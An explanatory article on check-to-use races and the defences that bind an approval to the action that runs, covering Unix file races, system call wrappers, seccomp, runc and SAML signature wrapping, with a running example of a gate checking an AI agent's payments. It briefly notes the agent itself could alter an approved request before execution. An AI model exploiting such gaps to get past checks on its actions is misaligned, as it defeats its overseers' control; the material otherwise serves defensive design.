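# Check-to-use races in guarded actions, and how canonical forms, hashes and nonces tie a check to the action that runs

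## What a check-to-use gap is and how a check can be tied to an action

A guarded action may run only after a policy, a program or a person has checked it. Operating systems guard file writes this way, login services guard access to accounts, and a company may have a rule or a colleague check an AI agent's payments before they go to the bank. The check and the action happen at different times and often in different programs. Sometimes the action that runs differs from the one that passed the check, because something changed in between or because two programs read it differently. Engineers call this flaw time-of-check to time-of-use, or TOCTOU.

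Suppose an AI agent that handles a company's invoices proposes to pay 4,800 euros to a supplier, Marlow Paper. The proposal goes to a gate, the component that checks a proposed action and allows or refuses it. This gate allows only payments of up to 5,000 euros to suppliers on the company's list. It approves the payment at 10:00, and at 10:02 an executor, the component that carries out allowed actions, sends the money. The check time is 10:00, the use time is 10:02, and the two minutes between them are the window. Even if the rule is sensible and the gate applies it correctly, 48,000 euros can still leave the account at 10:02, because the approval was based on the request and circumstances at 10:00, and either may have changed since.

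### Where the term comes from

The term "time of check to time of use" goes back to the mainframes of the 1970s. W. S. McPhee's article "Operating system integrity in OS/VS2" (IBM Systems Journal, 1974) described seven types of error in the predecessors of OS/VS2, an IBM operating system, and their remedies. Carlstedt's annotated bibliography, *Protection Errors in Operating Systems* (1978), lists "time-of-check-to-time-of-use problem" among the article's key terms. Carlstedt noted these terms as he reviewed each document, so the phrase is probably McPhee's own.

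*Portably Solving File TOCTTOU Races with Hardness Amplification*, by Tsafrir, Hertz and colleagues, quotes McPhee's description of the check-to-use problem. The problem requires an interval between a validity check and the operation it belongs to, and multitasking, which lets several programs take turns on one machine. Someone uses the interval to change the values the check relied on, and the control program (the privileged core of the system) then performs an operation it should have refused. The phrase "time-of-check to time-of-use" had spread by 1976, when *Security Analysis and Enhancements of Computer Operating Systems*, by Abbott, Chin and colleagues, described a "timing window" and noted that the problem was sometimes called by that name.

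Bishop and Dilger (1996), in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*, applied the idea to Unix files and spelled the abbreviation TOCTTOU. They credited the flaw's discovery to two research projects of the 1970s, one of which produced the report by Abbott and colleagues. Their contribution was to split the flaw into two conditions, both of which must hold for it to be exploitable. The programming condition holds when a program leaves an interval between an operation that creates an assumption and a later one that relies on it. The environmental condition holds when an attacker can make the assumption false during that interval. In the payment example, the programming condition holds by design, since the gate and executor act two minutes apart. Whether the environmental condition holds depends on who can write to the stored request, the supplier list and the account.

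The current definition is essentially the same. MITRE's *Time-of-check Time-of-use (TOCTOU) Race Condition*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes a product that checks a resource before using it, but the resource's state can change in between and invalidate the result of the check. GCVE's page of the same title, in a vulnerability database, counts 1,408 vulnerabilities that refer to this entry.

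Testing is a poor guide to how much these flaws matter, because an attacker may be able to arrange the timing that triggers them. In a companion report of the same title, on the ordering of operations that share data, Carlstedt (1978) pointed out that such errors seldom show up by accident, since they need an unlikely coincidence of timing, and that people can easily blame the damage on unreliable hardware. He thought that this obscurity was exactly what would attract a malicious user.

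### Three ways the gap opens

The most familiar way is for somebody to alter the request after the check. If the agent's proposal sits in a shared database until the executor collects it, an intruder, or the agent itself, can change 4,800 to 48,000 at 10:01, and the executor will send the larger amount. Abbott and colleagues describe the mainframe version. A user's program asks the control program to read data from a file into a memory buffer, and the control program confirms that the buffer's address lies in the user's own memory. While the request waits in a queue for the device, the user replaces the address with one inside the control program. The transfer then overwrites the control program's instructions with the user's own.

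The gap can also open when nobody alters anything. Suppose the agent writes the amount as "48.000". The gate follows the English convention, reads forty-eight euros and approves. The executor follows the German convention, in which a point separates thousands, and sends forty-eight thousand. This is a parser differential, where two programs read the same bytes as different content. Abbott and colleagues described a closely related flaw as a separate class, "inconsistent parameter validation", in which each routine checks its input thoroughly but by a different standard. In their example, the routine that creates a file permission accepts a user name containing a blank, while every routine that changes or deletes permissions treats the blank as an error. A user could then grant access to a file and never be able to withdraw it.

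A parser differential does not depend on a race. The executor would still send forty-eight thousand euros even if it acted at the same instant as the gate. MITRE's definition of TOCTOU, taken literally, excludes this case because the state of the resource never changes. Advisories often use the label anyway, and it does describe the outcome, since the executor uses different content from what the gate evaluated. But the label suggests remedies such as locks and shorter delays, which don't help here.

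The last way changes what the request refers to, while the request and its reading stay the same. The agent's proposal names "Marlow Paper" but gives no account number. The number comes from the company's supplier list, which somebody edits at 10:01, so the money goes to a stranger. Abbott and colleagues describe a system that identified programs by name alone, so a user could load a counterfeit under the name of a trusted routine and have the control program run it. Bishop and Dilger distinguish between a name that comes to point to a different object and a name that still points to the same object after the object's contents change. Both can happen to the payment. The edited list points the name to a different account, while the company's own account may have run low by 10:02, or a colleague may have paid the same invoice by hand at 10:01.

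Let *r* be the request and *s* the state of the world at check time, and let *r′* and *s′* be their values at use time. The gate approves *G*(*r*, *s*), the effect of the request as the gate interprets it. The executor produces *E*(*r′*, *s′*). The approved and actual effects are guaranteed to match if *r′* equals *r*, *E* and *G* interpret requests alike, and *s′* agrees with *s* in everything the request depends on. An altered request violates the first condition, a parser differential violates the second, and a change in relevant state violates the third. A defence that secures one condition may not secure the others.

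### Canonical forms, digests and signatures

The simplest remedy for an altered request is to pass values instead of references, which needs no cryptography. Carlstedt describes a supervisor procedure that validated its parameters in memory that the caller could still change, and notes that passing the values themselves would have prevented the error. For the payment, the gate passes its own copy of the request to the executor, and the executor never reads the shared database again. This is enough to stop alteration if a trusted channel connects the gate and the executor.

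Often there is no such channel, or the approval comes hours before the execution and the request has to wait somewhere in the meantime. The approval then needs a binding: something that makes it valid only for one specified action. (Bishop and Dilger use the same word for a different link, the one between a file's name and the file.)

The gate and the executor first need a shared way of writing an action, so that both can specify the same one. A program can write the payment with its fields in any order, with or without spaces, and with the amount as "4800" or "4800.00". A canonical form is the single agreed byte sequence that represents all these equivalent versions, and canonicalisation is the procedure that produces it. The procedure must be deterministic, so that the same input yields the same bytes on every machine. It must give two requests the same form if and only if they mean the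 same thing. It must also be idempotent, meaning that applying it again changes nothing.

The middle requirement is the hard one, and a procedure can fail it in two ways. If the procedure keeps trailing spaces, "Marlow Paper" with a space at the end counts as a different payee. Usually this is only a nuisance, because a valid approval fails to match. It becomes dangerous when the gate uses a list of forbidden payees, because a spelling missing from the list gets through. The opposite failure is worse. If the procedure drops the currency field because the company nearly always pays in euros, 4,800 euros and 4,800 pounds get the same form, so an approval for one is also valid for the other.

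When both the gate and the executor canonicalise the input, it matters that the procedure is idempotent, meaning that a second pass changes nothing. Web addresses can encode the letter A as "%41" and the percent sign as "%25". A procedure that decodes once per pass turns "%2541" into "%41". If the gate checks that result and the executor runs the procedure again, the executor ends up with "A", which the gate never checked.

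A sound canonical form removes the ambiguity in the payment amount. If it writes every amount with a decimal point and exactly two decimals, "48.000" has to become either 48.00 or 48000.00 before the gate evaluates it. Canonicalisation therefore addresses the parser differential, provided that the executor also works from the canonical output. It does not prevent alteration, because an altered request also has a valid canonical form. It does not detect changed state either, because the canonical form of "Marlow Paper" is the same before and after someone edits the supplier list.

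The gate can reduce the risk from changed state by resolving names before it evaluates the request. It looks up Marlow Paper's account number at 10:00 and writes it into the canonical form. Later edits to the supplier list don't affect this payment, because this piece of state is now part of the request. The gate could also write the account's balance into the form, but the actual balance would keep changing.

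A digest, the short, fixed-length output of a cryptographic hash function, makes the canonical form easy to compare. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 32-byte digest. In practice, that digest identifies one exact byte sequence, because nobody knows how to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 digest. The gate stores the digest of what it approved. The executor computes the digest of what it is about to run and refuses if the two differ, as they would if 4,800 had been changed to 48,000.

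The stored digest protects the payment only as long as an attacker cannot replace it. Computing a digest requires no secret, so an attacker who can write to both the request and the approval can change the amount and store a new digest to match. To prevent this, the gate can sign the digest with a private key that only it holds, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. A keyed code, or message authentication code, offers similar protection using one secret that the gate and executor share. It takes less computation than a signature, but either holder of the secret could have produced it, so it cannot be used to prove which of them approved the payment.

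Together, the digest and signature only detect alteration. In the notation above, they establish that *r′* equals *r*. If the raw message contains "48.000" and the gate signs the digest of those bytes, the signature verifies at the executor even if the gate read the number as forty-eight and the executor reads it as forty-eight thousand.

### Nonces, expiry times and atomic operations

Without a nonce, a signed approval to pay Marlow Paper 4,800 euros is still valid after the executor has used it, so anyone who presents it again, unchanged, triggers a second payment. A nonce is a value that the executor accepts only once. The gate includes a nonce in what it signs, and the executor keeps a list of used nonces and refuses any request that repeats one. Two genuine payments of the same amount to the same supplier carry different nonces, so the company can still pay Marlow Paper twice when it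 owes the money twice. Of the three openings, a replay falls under changed state, because the approval assumed that the payment had not yet gone out, and by the second presentation it had.

The list of used nonces introduces its own check-to-use gap. A July 2026 advisory listed by GCVE describes a software package that issues login tokens under OAuth, a protocol in which an application exchanges a one-time code for a token. The package looked up the code in one step and deleted it in another, so two requests that arrived together could both find the code before either deleted it, and both could redeem it. A value is guaranteed to be single-use only if the receiving system looks it up and invalidates it in one step.

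An expiry time limits how long an approval stays good. If the gate signs "valid until 10:05", a thief who finds the approval at noon can't use it, and the supplier list has only five minutes to change instead of perhaps a week. But the list can still change in those five minutes, and even a much shorter window isn't necessarily safe. Tsafrir and colleagues report that attackers of file systems learned to stretch windows of milliseconds for as long as they needed. Expiry also doesn't resolve the two readings of "48.000", which differ from the start.

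An atomic operation checks and acts in one step, so the state cannot change in between. In the payment example, the bank's database can confirm that the account holds 4,800 euros and debit it in a single transaction, so two payments cannot both spend the same balance. A conditional write is a lighter version. The executor sends the payment with a condition, for example that Marlow Paper's record is still at version 7, and the receiving system carries out the request only if the condition holds at that moment.

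An atomic operation removes what Bishop and Dilger call the programming condition, because it leaves no interval between check and use. Digests and signatures allow the interval but make tampering during it detectable. Atomicity would be the cleaner solution if it were always available, but it covers only the state that one system controls. A company's database cannot freeze the state of a supplier's bank or a sanctions list that another organisation maintains. Human approval also cannot fit inside a step that lasts microseconds. Someone who approves a payment before lunch relies on the morning's facts, so the executor must retest whichever of those facts still matter at the time of use. An atomic debit also does not check where the instruction came from, so it will debit 48,000 euros as reliably as 4,800 if the balance is sufficient.

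No single tool covers all three openings, so a careful design combines them. The gate canonicalises the request, including the supplier's account number, and evaluates the result. It then writes an approval record, which stores what it approved, on whose authority, for how long and for which execution. For the payment, the record contains the digest of the canonical form, the gate's identity, an expiry time and a nonce, all under one signature. At 10:02 the executor verifies the signature, checks that the approval has not expired, recomputes the digest and, in one atomic step, confirms that the nonce is unused and marks it used. It attaches conditions for any state that can still change, then builds the instruction for the bank.

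Binding works only if the executor runs exactly the form that the gate evaluated. Suppose the gate canonicalised "48.000" to 48.00 and approved it. The executor canonicalises the message by the same procedure and finds that the digests match, but then fills in the bank's form from the agent's original message. The bank interprets "48.000" as forty-eight thousand and transfers that many euros. Canonicalising the input before evaluation therefore cannot close the gap by itself, although designers sometimes present it as if it did. For a human gate, the evaluated form is whatever the screen displayed, which may have little in common with the bytes that the person's key signs.

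## Operating systems: file names and call arguments that change after the check

Even when the gate and the executor are consecutive lines of the same program, an attacker can act between them. In the best-studied case, a Unix program checks a file by name and then opens it by name.

### Checking a file by its path

Unix normally runs a program with the permissions of the person who started it, but a setuid program runs with the permissions of its owner. *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit* (Borisov, Johnson and colleagues, 2005) gives the example of a printing program owned by root, the account that may read and write every file on the machine. The program needs root's permissions to put documents into the print queue, which ordinary users can't access. But those permissions also let it read everyone's files, so before it prints a document, it has to check whether the user who started it may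 read that document.

Unix has had the access() call for this purpose since 1979. Suppose a user named Mara asks to print /home/mara/report.txt. The program calls access() with that path, and the kernel, the privileged core of the system, reports whether Mara herself may read the file. If she may, the program calls open() with the same path. This second call uses root's permissions, so it succeeds on any file. It returns a file descriptor, a small number that identifies the open file in later calls, and the program uses it to read the document.

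*Fixing Races for Fun and Profit* (Dean and Hu, 2004) points out that each of the two calls is atomic but the pair is not. Both calls receive the same string, and the kernel looks it up from scratch each time. It starts at the top directory, finds "home" there, then "mara", then "report.txt", and the result depends on what those directories contain at that moment. Mara owns her home directory, so she can rename or delete anything in it, or add a symbolic link, a small file that redirects the lookup to another path. If report.txt is her own document during access() and a link to the system's password file during open(), the program prints the password file. In the notation of the previous section, the request *r* and the kernel that interprets it stay the same, but the state *s* changes.

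The file system internally identifies each file by its inode, a record that holds the file's owner, its permission bits and the location of its data. A path leads to an inode, and anyone who can write to a directory along the path can make it lead to a different inode. Payer and Gross, in *Protecting Applications Against TOCTTOU Races by User-Space Caching of File Metadata*, call the mapping from names to inodes volatile and note that applications still identify files mainly by name.

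Permissions make this worse, because the right to read a file depends on every directory in its path. If Mara may not enter a directory, she may not read anything inside it, even if the file's own permission bits allow it. A program therefore can't tell from the inode alone whether she may read a file. It has to check the path, and the result can be out of date before the next line of code runs.

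Many other calls have the same weakness. *TOCTTOU Vulnerabilities in UNIX-Style File Systems*, by Wei and Pu, lists 224 pairs of file-system calls that can lead to a successful attack and reports new flaws of this kind in widely used programs, including the text editors vi and emacs. A common variant involves temporary files. A program checks that a name is free in a directory that all users share, then creates a file under that name. If somebody places a link there between the two steps, the program writes through the link and overwrites a sensitive file elsewhere, as Cowan, Beattie and colleagues describe in *RaceGuard*. By September 2007, the US National Vulnerability Database held 450 entries for symbolic-link attacks, according to Tsafrir and colleagues.

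Unix offers an atomic operation for creating temporary files. If a program calls open() with the flags O_CREAT and O_EXCL, the kernel creates the file only if nothing has that name yet, and otherwise the call fails. There is no similar flag for opening a file only if Mara may read it.

### Why a canonical path does not help

The same file can have many paths. /home/mara/report.txt and /home/mara/letters/../report.txt refer to the same file, since ".." means "one directory up", and symbolic links can create more paths to it. The library function realpath() converts them all to one canonical path, which starts at the top directory and contains no ".." or symbolic links. Programmers often use it to confine a program to one directory. The program canonicalises the path, confirms that the result begins with /home/mara/, and opens the file.

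Checking the path that realpath() returns fixes one problem. A check on the raw string would accept /home/mara/../../etc/shadow, which starts with the right directory but leads to the password file. However, realpath() only returns another string, and the kernel looks up whichever string the program then passes to open(). If the program passes the original path, the kernel follows whatever links are there at that moment. The canonical path had no links when realpath() produced it, but Mara could have replaced one of its directories with a link since then. Calling realpath() again just before open() gives her less time to make the change but doesn't prevent it.

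In the payment example, replacing "Marlow Paper" with an account number before the check helped because an account number keeps referring to the same account. The realpath() function only replaces one name with another, and the new name can later refer to a different file. Its output also depends on the state of the file system, so the same path can have a different canonical form a moment later. Signing a digest of the canonical path would not help either, because the executor could verify the signature on the right string and still open the wrong file. Similarly, an approved agent command can run different code if somebody edits the script it names.

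### Repeated checks and their defeat

Opening the file first and calling access() afterwards does not prevent the race. According to a 1994 message to Bugtraq, a security mailing list, the attacker can switch the link before open() and switch it back before access() runs, so the check misses the switch.

Dean and Hu proved that longer sequences fail too. They assume that the program can get information about the user's rights only through the path, that no call both checks those rights and returns something that stays attached to the file, and that the attacker can win every race. They write the program's calls as a string of *a*'s and *o*'s, where *a* is a permission check and *o* is any other call. The attacker puts a permitted file at the path just before each *a* and the protected file there just after it. Every check then passes, and all the other calls reach the same protected file,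 so the program finds no inconsistency however often it compares its results. The proof applies to any system, not just file systems, in which nobody can check a thing and acquire it in one atomic operation.

Dean and Hu then gave up the third assumption, because in practice the races were hard to win. Their attack program succeeded 14 times in a million attempts on a single-processor machine running FreeBSD, though 117,573 times in a million on a Solaris machine with two processors. They proposed that the program call access() and open() once and then repeat the pair in *k* further rounds, confirming each time that it had opened the same inode as before. The attacker must show the permitted file to every access() and the protected file to every open(). That makes 2*k* + 2 calls with 2*k* + 1 intervals between them, and the attacker has to win a race in each interval. If the races are independent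 and the attacker wins each with probability *p*, the chance of winning them all is roughly

*P* ≈ *p*²ᵏ⁺¹

Dean and Hu suggested *k* = 7, which gives fifteen races. If the attacker's chance of winning each race is *p* = 0.1, the chance of winning all fifteen is 10⁻¹⁵. A million attempts took Dean and Hu between 13 and 56 hours. At 20 hours per million, an attacker would expect to wait over two million years for one success. At the rate they measured on the Solaris machine, nearly 0.12, the chance is about eleven times higher, and the expected wait is still about 200,000 years. But at *p* = 0.99, the chance of winning all fifteen races is 86 per cent.

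When they made the races easy to win and let the attacker synchronize perfectly with the program, the attack almost always succeeded, even for moderately large *k*, so they inserted random delays between the calls. In a test of easy races with these delays, successes on Linux fell from 99,992 in 100,000 attempts with no extra rounds to 550 with five, which fits the multiplication in the formula well.

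A year later Borisov and colleagues broke the scheme and showed that the probabilities needn't be small. The assumption that they were small mattered more than the assumption of independence, which Dean and Hu had already conceded was unrealistic. Dean and Hu had argued that a product of fifteen small probabilities is small even if they vary.

The attack works because the user chooses the path and so decides how much work the lookup takes. A path through thousands of nested directories and links, called a maze, can force the Linux kernel to read over 300 megabytes from disk to resolve a single name. While the disk is busy, the kernel suspends the program and lets other processes run, so the attacker's process can run in the middle of each call. The kernel also records when it last followed a link. The attacker can use that record to tell that a call has begun, so random delays between the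 calls make no difference.

With *k* = 7, the attack succeeded in 92 of 100 trials on FreeBSD, 98 on Linux and 100 on Solaris. If the fifteen races were independent, the attacker won each one about 99.4 per cent of the time even on FreeBSD. Adding rounds did not stop the attack. With *k* = 100, it succeeded in 22 of 100 trials on Linux, 83 on Solaris and 100 on FreeBSD. With *k* = 1,000 and larger mazes, it succeeded in 83 of 100 trials on Linux. It also succeeded in between 19 and 88 of 100 trials against a variant in which the program chose at random between access() and open(), because the attacker could tell from the operating system which call was in progress.

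Hu conceded on his website, in a passage that Tsafrir and colleagues quote, that the scheme had been "beautifully and thoroughly demolished". The theorem about 2*k* + 1 races is still correct. The scheme failed because Dean and Hu had estimated *p* from their own attack program, which did nothing to slow its victim down, and a better attack had a different *p*.

In 2008, Tsafrir and colleagues proposed a defence meant to stop the attacker from controlling the timing. It splits the path into its components and runs the repeated checks on one component at a time, so the kernel has no nested directories to traverse during a check. Each round also confirms that the component is not a link. To get a pessimistic estimate, they built a version of the defending program that signalled every step to the attacker before taking it. The attacker still won at most about 6 per cent of rounds.

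If a round takes time *t* and the attacker needs *k* wins in a row, each with probability *p*, the expected time to a success is *t* · *p*⁻ᵏ. On the most vulnerable machine with a local disk, this was a little over a month for *k* = 7, about two and a half years for *k* = 8 and 53 years for *k* = 9. Tsafrir and colleagues considered *k* = 9 the safer choice. But over a network file system, one machine's expected time for *k* = 9 was only 0.8 years, a thin margin for a server that runs for a decade. They stated that all these figures assume attackers would find no systematic way to slow down the lookup of a single name.

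Cai, Gui and Johnson found one the next year and described it in *Exploiting Unix File-System Races via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* (2009). The kernel keeps recently used file names in a hash table, which sorts entries into buckets so that each search is short. An attacker can create many files whose names all fall into the same bucket as the name under check. The kernel then has to search through all of them, and a single call can use up the program's whole turn on the processor. The same technique defeated an earlier defence that watched for races from inside the kernel. Cai, Gui and Johnson concluded that programmers should use provably secure methods.

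Tsafrir and colleagues had already sketched a method that doesn't rely on chance, and *Portably Preventing File Race Attacks with User-Mode Path Resolution*, by Tsafrir, Hertz and colleagues, developed it further. The program still walks the path one component at a time, but it opens each component and then uses the opened object's owner and permission bits to decide whether the user may continue. The number of rounds no longer matters, because the program bases each decision on an object it already has open.

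### Opening first and keeping the descriptor

A program doesn't need access() if it calls open() with the user's permissions instead of root's. The kernel then checks Mara's rights along the path and returns a descriptor fixed to the file, all in one call. Dean and Hu's theorem assumes that no call does both. They excluded this route because the calls for switching permissions behave differently from one Unix to another and sometimes fail silently.

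Borisov and colleagues recommend a version in which the program starts a second process that permanently gives up root's permissions, opens the file as Mara and hands the descriptor back. On their Linux machine this took 135 microseconds, compared with 3 for the insecure pair of calls. Dean and Hu's scheme of repeated checks took 30 microseconds with *k* = 7 and 393 with *k* = 100, which was still insecure. Borisov and colleagues describe their method as portable. Tsafrir and colleagues disagree because both giving up permissions and passing descriptors vary between systems, but their objection is about convenience rather than safety.

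It works because a descriptor stays attached to the same inode for as long as it is open. Mara can rename the file, delete it or put a link in its place, and the descriptor still refers to the file that open() found. This suggests that programs should generally open a file once, check the open descriptor, and then use that descriptor. The call fstat() reports the type, owner and permission bits of an open file, and most other file operations also have a version that takes a descriptor instead of a name.

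A mail server that runs as root and appends messages to a user's inbox has the same gap as the printing program if it checks that the inbox name isn't a link and then opens it. If it opens the inbox first, it can use fstat() to confirm that the open file is an ordinary file owned by the right user, and then append through the same descriptor. The ownership check matters because of hard links, which are additional names for the same inode. A hard link to the password file looks like an ordinary file, but its owner is still root.

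Opening the file must be harmless, because it now happens before the check. The O_TRUNC flag to open() empties the file immediately, so the program should leave it out and empty the file through the descriptor only after the check, if at all. Dean and Hu mention another side effect of opening: some tape drives rewind when a program opens them.

fstat() can't replace access(), because it reports the permission bits of the file but gives no information about the directories on the way to it. Several researchers have suggested a new call that would check a user's access from the descriptor alone. Tsafrir and colleagues argue that no such call is possible, because the same inode may have two paths, one open to Mara and the other closed to her. A program can check from the descriptor whether an open file is the kind of object it expected, but it needs a lookup with Mara's permissions to determine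 whether she may reach the file by a certain path.

Sometimes a program must control where a path leads, for example to stay inside one directory. The flag O_NOFOLLOW makes open() fail if the path ends in a symbolic link, but as Tsafrir and colleagues note, it covers only the last component, and any earlier directory can still be a link. The call openat() looks up a name relative to a directory the program already holds open, so the program can walk down the path one component at a time, refuse links at each step and never look up an earlier component again.

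In 2020, Linux added openat2(), a call that lets the kernel resolve the whole path under rules that the program sets. With RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS, the kernel refuses symbolic links anywhere in the path. With RESOLVE_BENEATH, it refuses any path that leaves the starting directory. With RESOLVE_IN_ROOT, it treats the starting directory as the top of the file system, so even an absolute link stays inside. Programmers hoped to get this confinement from realpath(), but with openat2() the kernel applies the rule during the lookup that produces the descriptor. However, other Unix systems don't have the call.

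Deleting a file still requires a name, because the kernel removes the directory's entry for the file. Tsafrir and colleagues discuss a clean-up job that runs as root and deletes old files from the shared temporary directory. If an attacker replaces a subdirectory with a link at the right moment, the job can delete the system's password file. The job avoids this if it holds the subdirectory open and deletes a single name inside it. A small race remains, because the attacker can still swap that last name for a link, but the job then deletes only the attacker's own link and does no damage.

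A descriptor identifies a file, but anyone with write access can still change the file's contents after the program has inspected them. If the check concerns the contents, the program has to read them into memory that nobody else can write to, then check and use that copy.

### Call arguments in shared memory

The same problem arises when the kernel reads a program's memory. In a system call (a request to the kernel), a program passes small values such as numbers directly. Longer arguments, such as a path or a network address, stay in the program's own memory, and the call passes only their location. A second thread of the same program (threads run side by side and share memory) can rewrite these arguments while the call is in progress.

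Watson's *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* examined this problem in wrappers that intercept each system call on its way to the kernel, inspect its arguments and allow or refuse it. The wrapper is the gate, and the kernel is the executor. Antivirus products widely used wrappers because they required no changes to the kernel. Watson presented his results at a workshop on attack techniques in August 2007, as he reported in *USENIX WOOT07, Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (Light Blue Touchpaper, 2007).

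The flaw arises because the wrapper and the kernel copy the longer arguments, such as a path or address, from the program's memory separately. The wrapper checks its copy, and the kernel then makes its own. If the program changes the argument between the two copies, the kernel receives a value that the wrapper never checked. The mainframe flaw that Abbott and colleagues described worked the same way, but there the request waited in a queue, whereas here the window lasts only from one copy to the next.

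Watson tested three wrapper systems and broke all of them. One, the Generic Software Wrappers Toolkit, came with 23 wrappers for Unix, and 16 of them had at least one such flaw. Among the exceptions he lists, one wrapper only counted calls, another looked only at the number that identifies each call, and a third relied on the kernel's own record of who was running the program. None of this information was in memory that the calling program could rewrite.

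Watson distinguishes three results of the race. First, an attacker can get past an access check. Watson did this to Sysjail, a tool that confined programs to one network address, by replacing the address between Sysjail's check and the kernel's use of it. Second, an attacker can falsify the log. Watson caused a test version of sudo, a tool that lets users run selected commands with another account's rights, to record the wrong commands. Third, if a wrapper repairs an unsafe argument instead of refusing it, and writes the safe value into the program's memory, the program can overwrite that value before the kernel reads it. A gate that corrects requests therefore has to keep the corrected version where the requester can't edit it.

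In the toolkit, the windows mostly lasted between 5,000 and 15,000 processor cycles, or under five microseconds on Watson's machine. For sudo the window was more than 430,000 cycles, about 134 microseconds. The length of the window made no measurable difference to how hard an attack was, and he succeeded every time with every package. On a machine with several processors, the attacking thread runs at the same time as the kernel. With only one processor, the attacker can arrange for part of the argument to be out on disk, so that the kernel has to wait for it partway through copying.

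Watson's analysis suggests copying the arguments once, then checking and using only that copy, as when the payment gate hands the executor its own copy of the request. The copy must be in memory that the caller can't write to. If the caller changes the original during copying, the copy may contain a mixture of old and new bytes, but this doesn't matter because the gate checks the same mixture that the executor runs. The check must not start until the copy is complete, and neither the check nor the execution may read the original afterwards, even for a detail such as the argument's length.

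This rule is hard for a wrapper to follow because it cannot control the copy the kernel makes. Some designers made the memory holding the arguments read-only during the call, but this could crash ordinary programs that kept unrelated data nearby, and Watson found that the implementation he tested left other routes to the same memory open. Others had the kernel read from a protected cache, which was considerably slower. Watson preferred two more thorough changes. One is a message-passing design, in which the program delivers all its arguments at once, so the wrapper and the kernel use the same values. The other moves the security check into the kernel, where it runs at the point of use while the kernel holds a lock on the object concerned. Linux Security Modules, the framework behind SELinux, takes this second approach.

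Copying an argument once prevents an attacker from changing its value, but not from changing what that value refers to. Watson calls the first kind of race syntactic and the second semantic. The system still looks up a path after a gate has safely copied it, so a program that handles paths needs both the private copy of the string and the descriptor for the file. Watson mentions a system called Ostia that combines them. A separate monitor process opens files for the program and passes back the descriptors.

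### The same mistakes in current systems

Linux now has a system call filter, seccomp, that avoids Watson's problem by checking only the call's number and the values that the program passes directly. It can't follow a pointer into the program's memory, where the file path is stored, so it can stop a program from opening any files but can't block only certain paths.

A later addition, seccomp user notification, reintroduces the problem. The kernel pauses the calling thread and notifies a supervisor, another process that can read the caller's memory. The supervisor can then carry out the operation itself and supply the result, or tell the kernel to continue with the original call. The Linux manual warns that this mechanism cannot implement a security policy. If the supervisor reads a harmless path and tells the kernel to continue, the kernel reads the path again from memory that the caller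 may have changed. According to the manual, "continue" is safe only if something else, such as the kernel's ordinary permission checks, would stop the call if its arguments changed. The supervisor can avoid the second read by copying the path, opening the file itself and giving the caller the descriptor.

The manual also covers stale process numbers. The notification identifies the caller by its process number, which Linux can give to a new process once the caller has died. The supervisor should open the caller's memory first, then check with the kernel that the notification is still valid. If it is, the open memory belongs to the right process. This order is the same as for the mail server, but with a process number instead of a file name.

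Experienced programmers still make mistakes in handling file names. In November 2025 the maintainers of runc disclosed several related flaws, including CVE-2025-31133. Docker and Kubernetes use runc to start containers, which are groups of processes that share the host machine's kernel but can access only a restricted set of files. To hide sensitive kernel files from a container, runc covers them with /dev/null, a device that discards everything written to it. The flawed versions looked up this device by name among the container's own files, without properly verifying that the name still led to the real device. An attacker who could replace /dev/null with a symbolic link while the container was starting could make runc expose a writable kernel control file, and from there could take over the host. The repaired versions open /dev/null first and confirm that the opened object is the real null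 device before using it.

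## SAML logins: signed XML that two parsers read differently

The Security Assertion Markup Language (SAML) lets one website, the identity provider, vouch for a user to another, the service. It does this with a signed statement about the user, called an assertion. The assertion is written in XML, a text format that nests labelled elements inside one another.

Suppose Mara wants to use an invoicing site that accepts logins from her employer. The site redirects her browser to the employer's identity provider. After she logs in, the provider signs an assertion that names her, and her browser carries it back to the site. Mara can therefore edit the assertion before the site receives it. Encrypting the connections to the provider and the site doesn't prevent this, because her browser is an endpoint of both. The site relies on the signature to detect any change.

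The gate is the code that verifies the signature, and the executor is the code that reads the user's name and opens a session. The races in the previous section needed somebody to change a file or an argument after the check. Here the document can stay the same, and the wrong person still gets in if the gate and the executor treat different elements as the assertion.

### How a service verifies an assertion

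XML Signature, the standard that SAML uses, works in two layers. The assertion normally contains a signature element, and inside that is a block called SignedInfo, which holds the assertion's ID and digest. The provider's private key signs only SignedInfo. The signature protects the digest, and the digest protects the assertion. A service checks both and then reads the name:

1. It finds the signature element and reads the ID in SignedInfo.
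2. It finds the element with that ID, takes the signature element out of it (a digest can't cover itself) and canonicalises the rest.
3. It computes the digest of the canonical form and compares it with the digest in SignedInfo.
4. It canonicalises SignedInfo and verifies the provider's signature on the result.
5. It reads the user's name from the assertion.

W3C's *XML Signature Best Practices* (2013) recommends doing step 4 before steps 2 and 3. A signature can include transforms, which are instructions for processing the signed element before the digest is computed, and until step 4 is done they may come from an attacker. One example in the guide is a transform with nested loops that take 100 million operations on a document of 100 elements.

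### What XML canonicalisation does

Programs that handle XML often rewrite it. One may reorder an element's attributes, and another may replace single quotes with double quotes. Neither change affects what the document means, but either would change a digest of the raw text, and the signature would fail verification.

*Canonical XML Version 1.0* (Boyer, 2001) defines a form that survives such rewriting. It encodes the text as UTF-8, standardizes line breaks, sorts each element's attributes and puts their values in double quotes. It writes an empty element as a start tag followed by an end tag, and replaces abbreviations defined elsewhere in the document with their full text. It also removes redundant namespace declarations, which identify the vocabulary an element's name belongs to. It keeps spaces inside the text because they might matter. SAML uses a later variant that handles namespaces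 differently, so that a signed element can move to another document.

Boyer claimed that documents with the same canonical form are equivalent, with a few unusual exceptions. But canonical forms can also differ between documents that mean the same thing to an application, such as one that treats the colours "black" and "rgb(0,0,0)" as equal. Boyer thought no procedure could catch all such cases.

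That claim holds only if the details that canonicalization discards also make no difference to the application. Canonical XML normally leaves out comments. If Mara inserts a comment into the middle of her signed user name, the digest stays the same, but a program that reads only the text before the comment gets a shorter name, which may belong to somebody else. PortSwigger's *The Fragile Lock* notes that attackers have already exploited the treatment of comments.

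### Signature wrapping

A more general attack does not change the content of the signed assertion. Mara logs in normally and keeps the signed assertion that names her. She then moves it to a part of the document where the format permits arbitrary content, and writes a new assertion naming the finance director where the invoicing site expects to find one.

In this attack, called signature wrapping, the verification code looks up the signed ID and finds Mara's genuine assertion in its new place. The canonical form is correct, the digest matches and the signature is valid, so the code reports success. The login code then reads the assertion in the usual position and opens a session for the finance director.

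The flaw is that the verification code checks one element but typically returns only "valid" or "invalid", which the login code treats as applying to the whole document. The login code then has to look for the assertion again, using its own rule.

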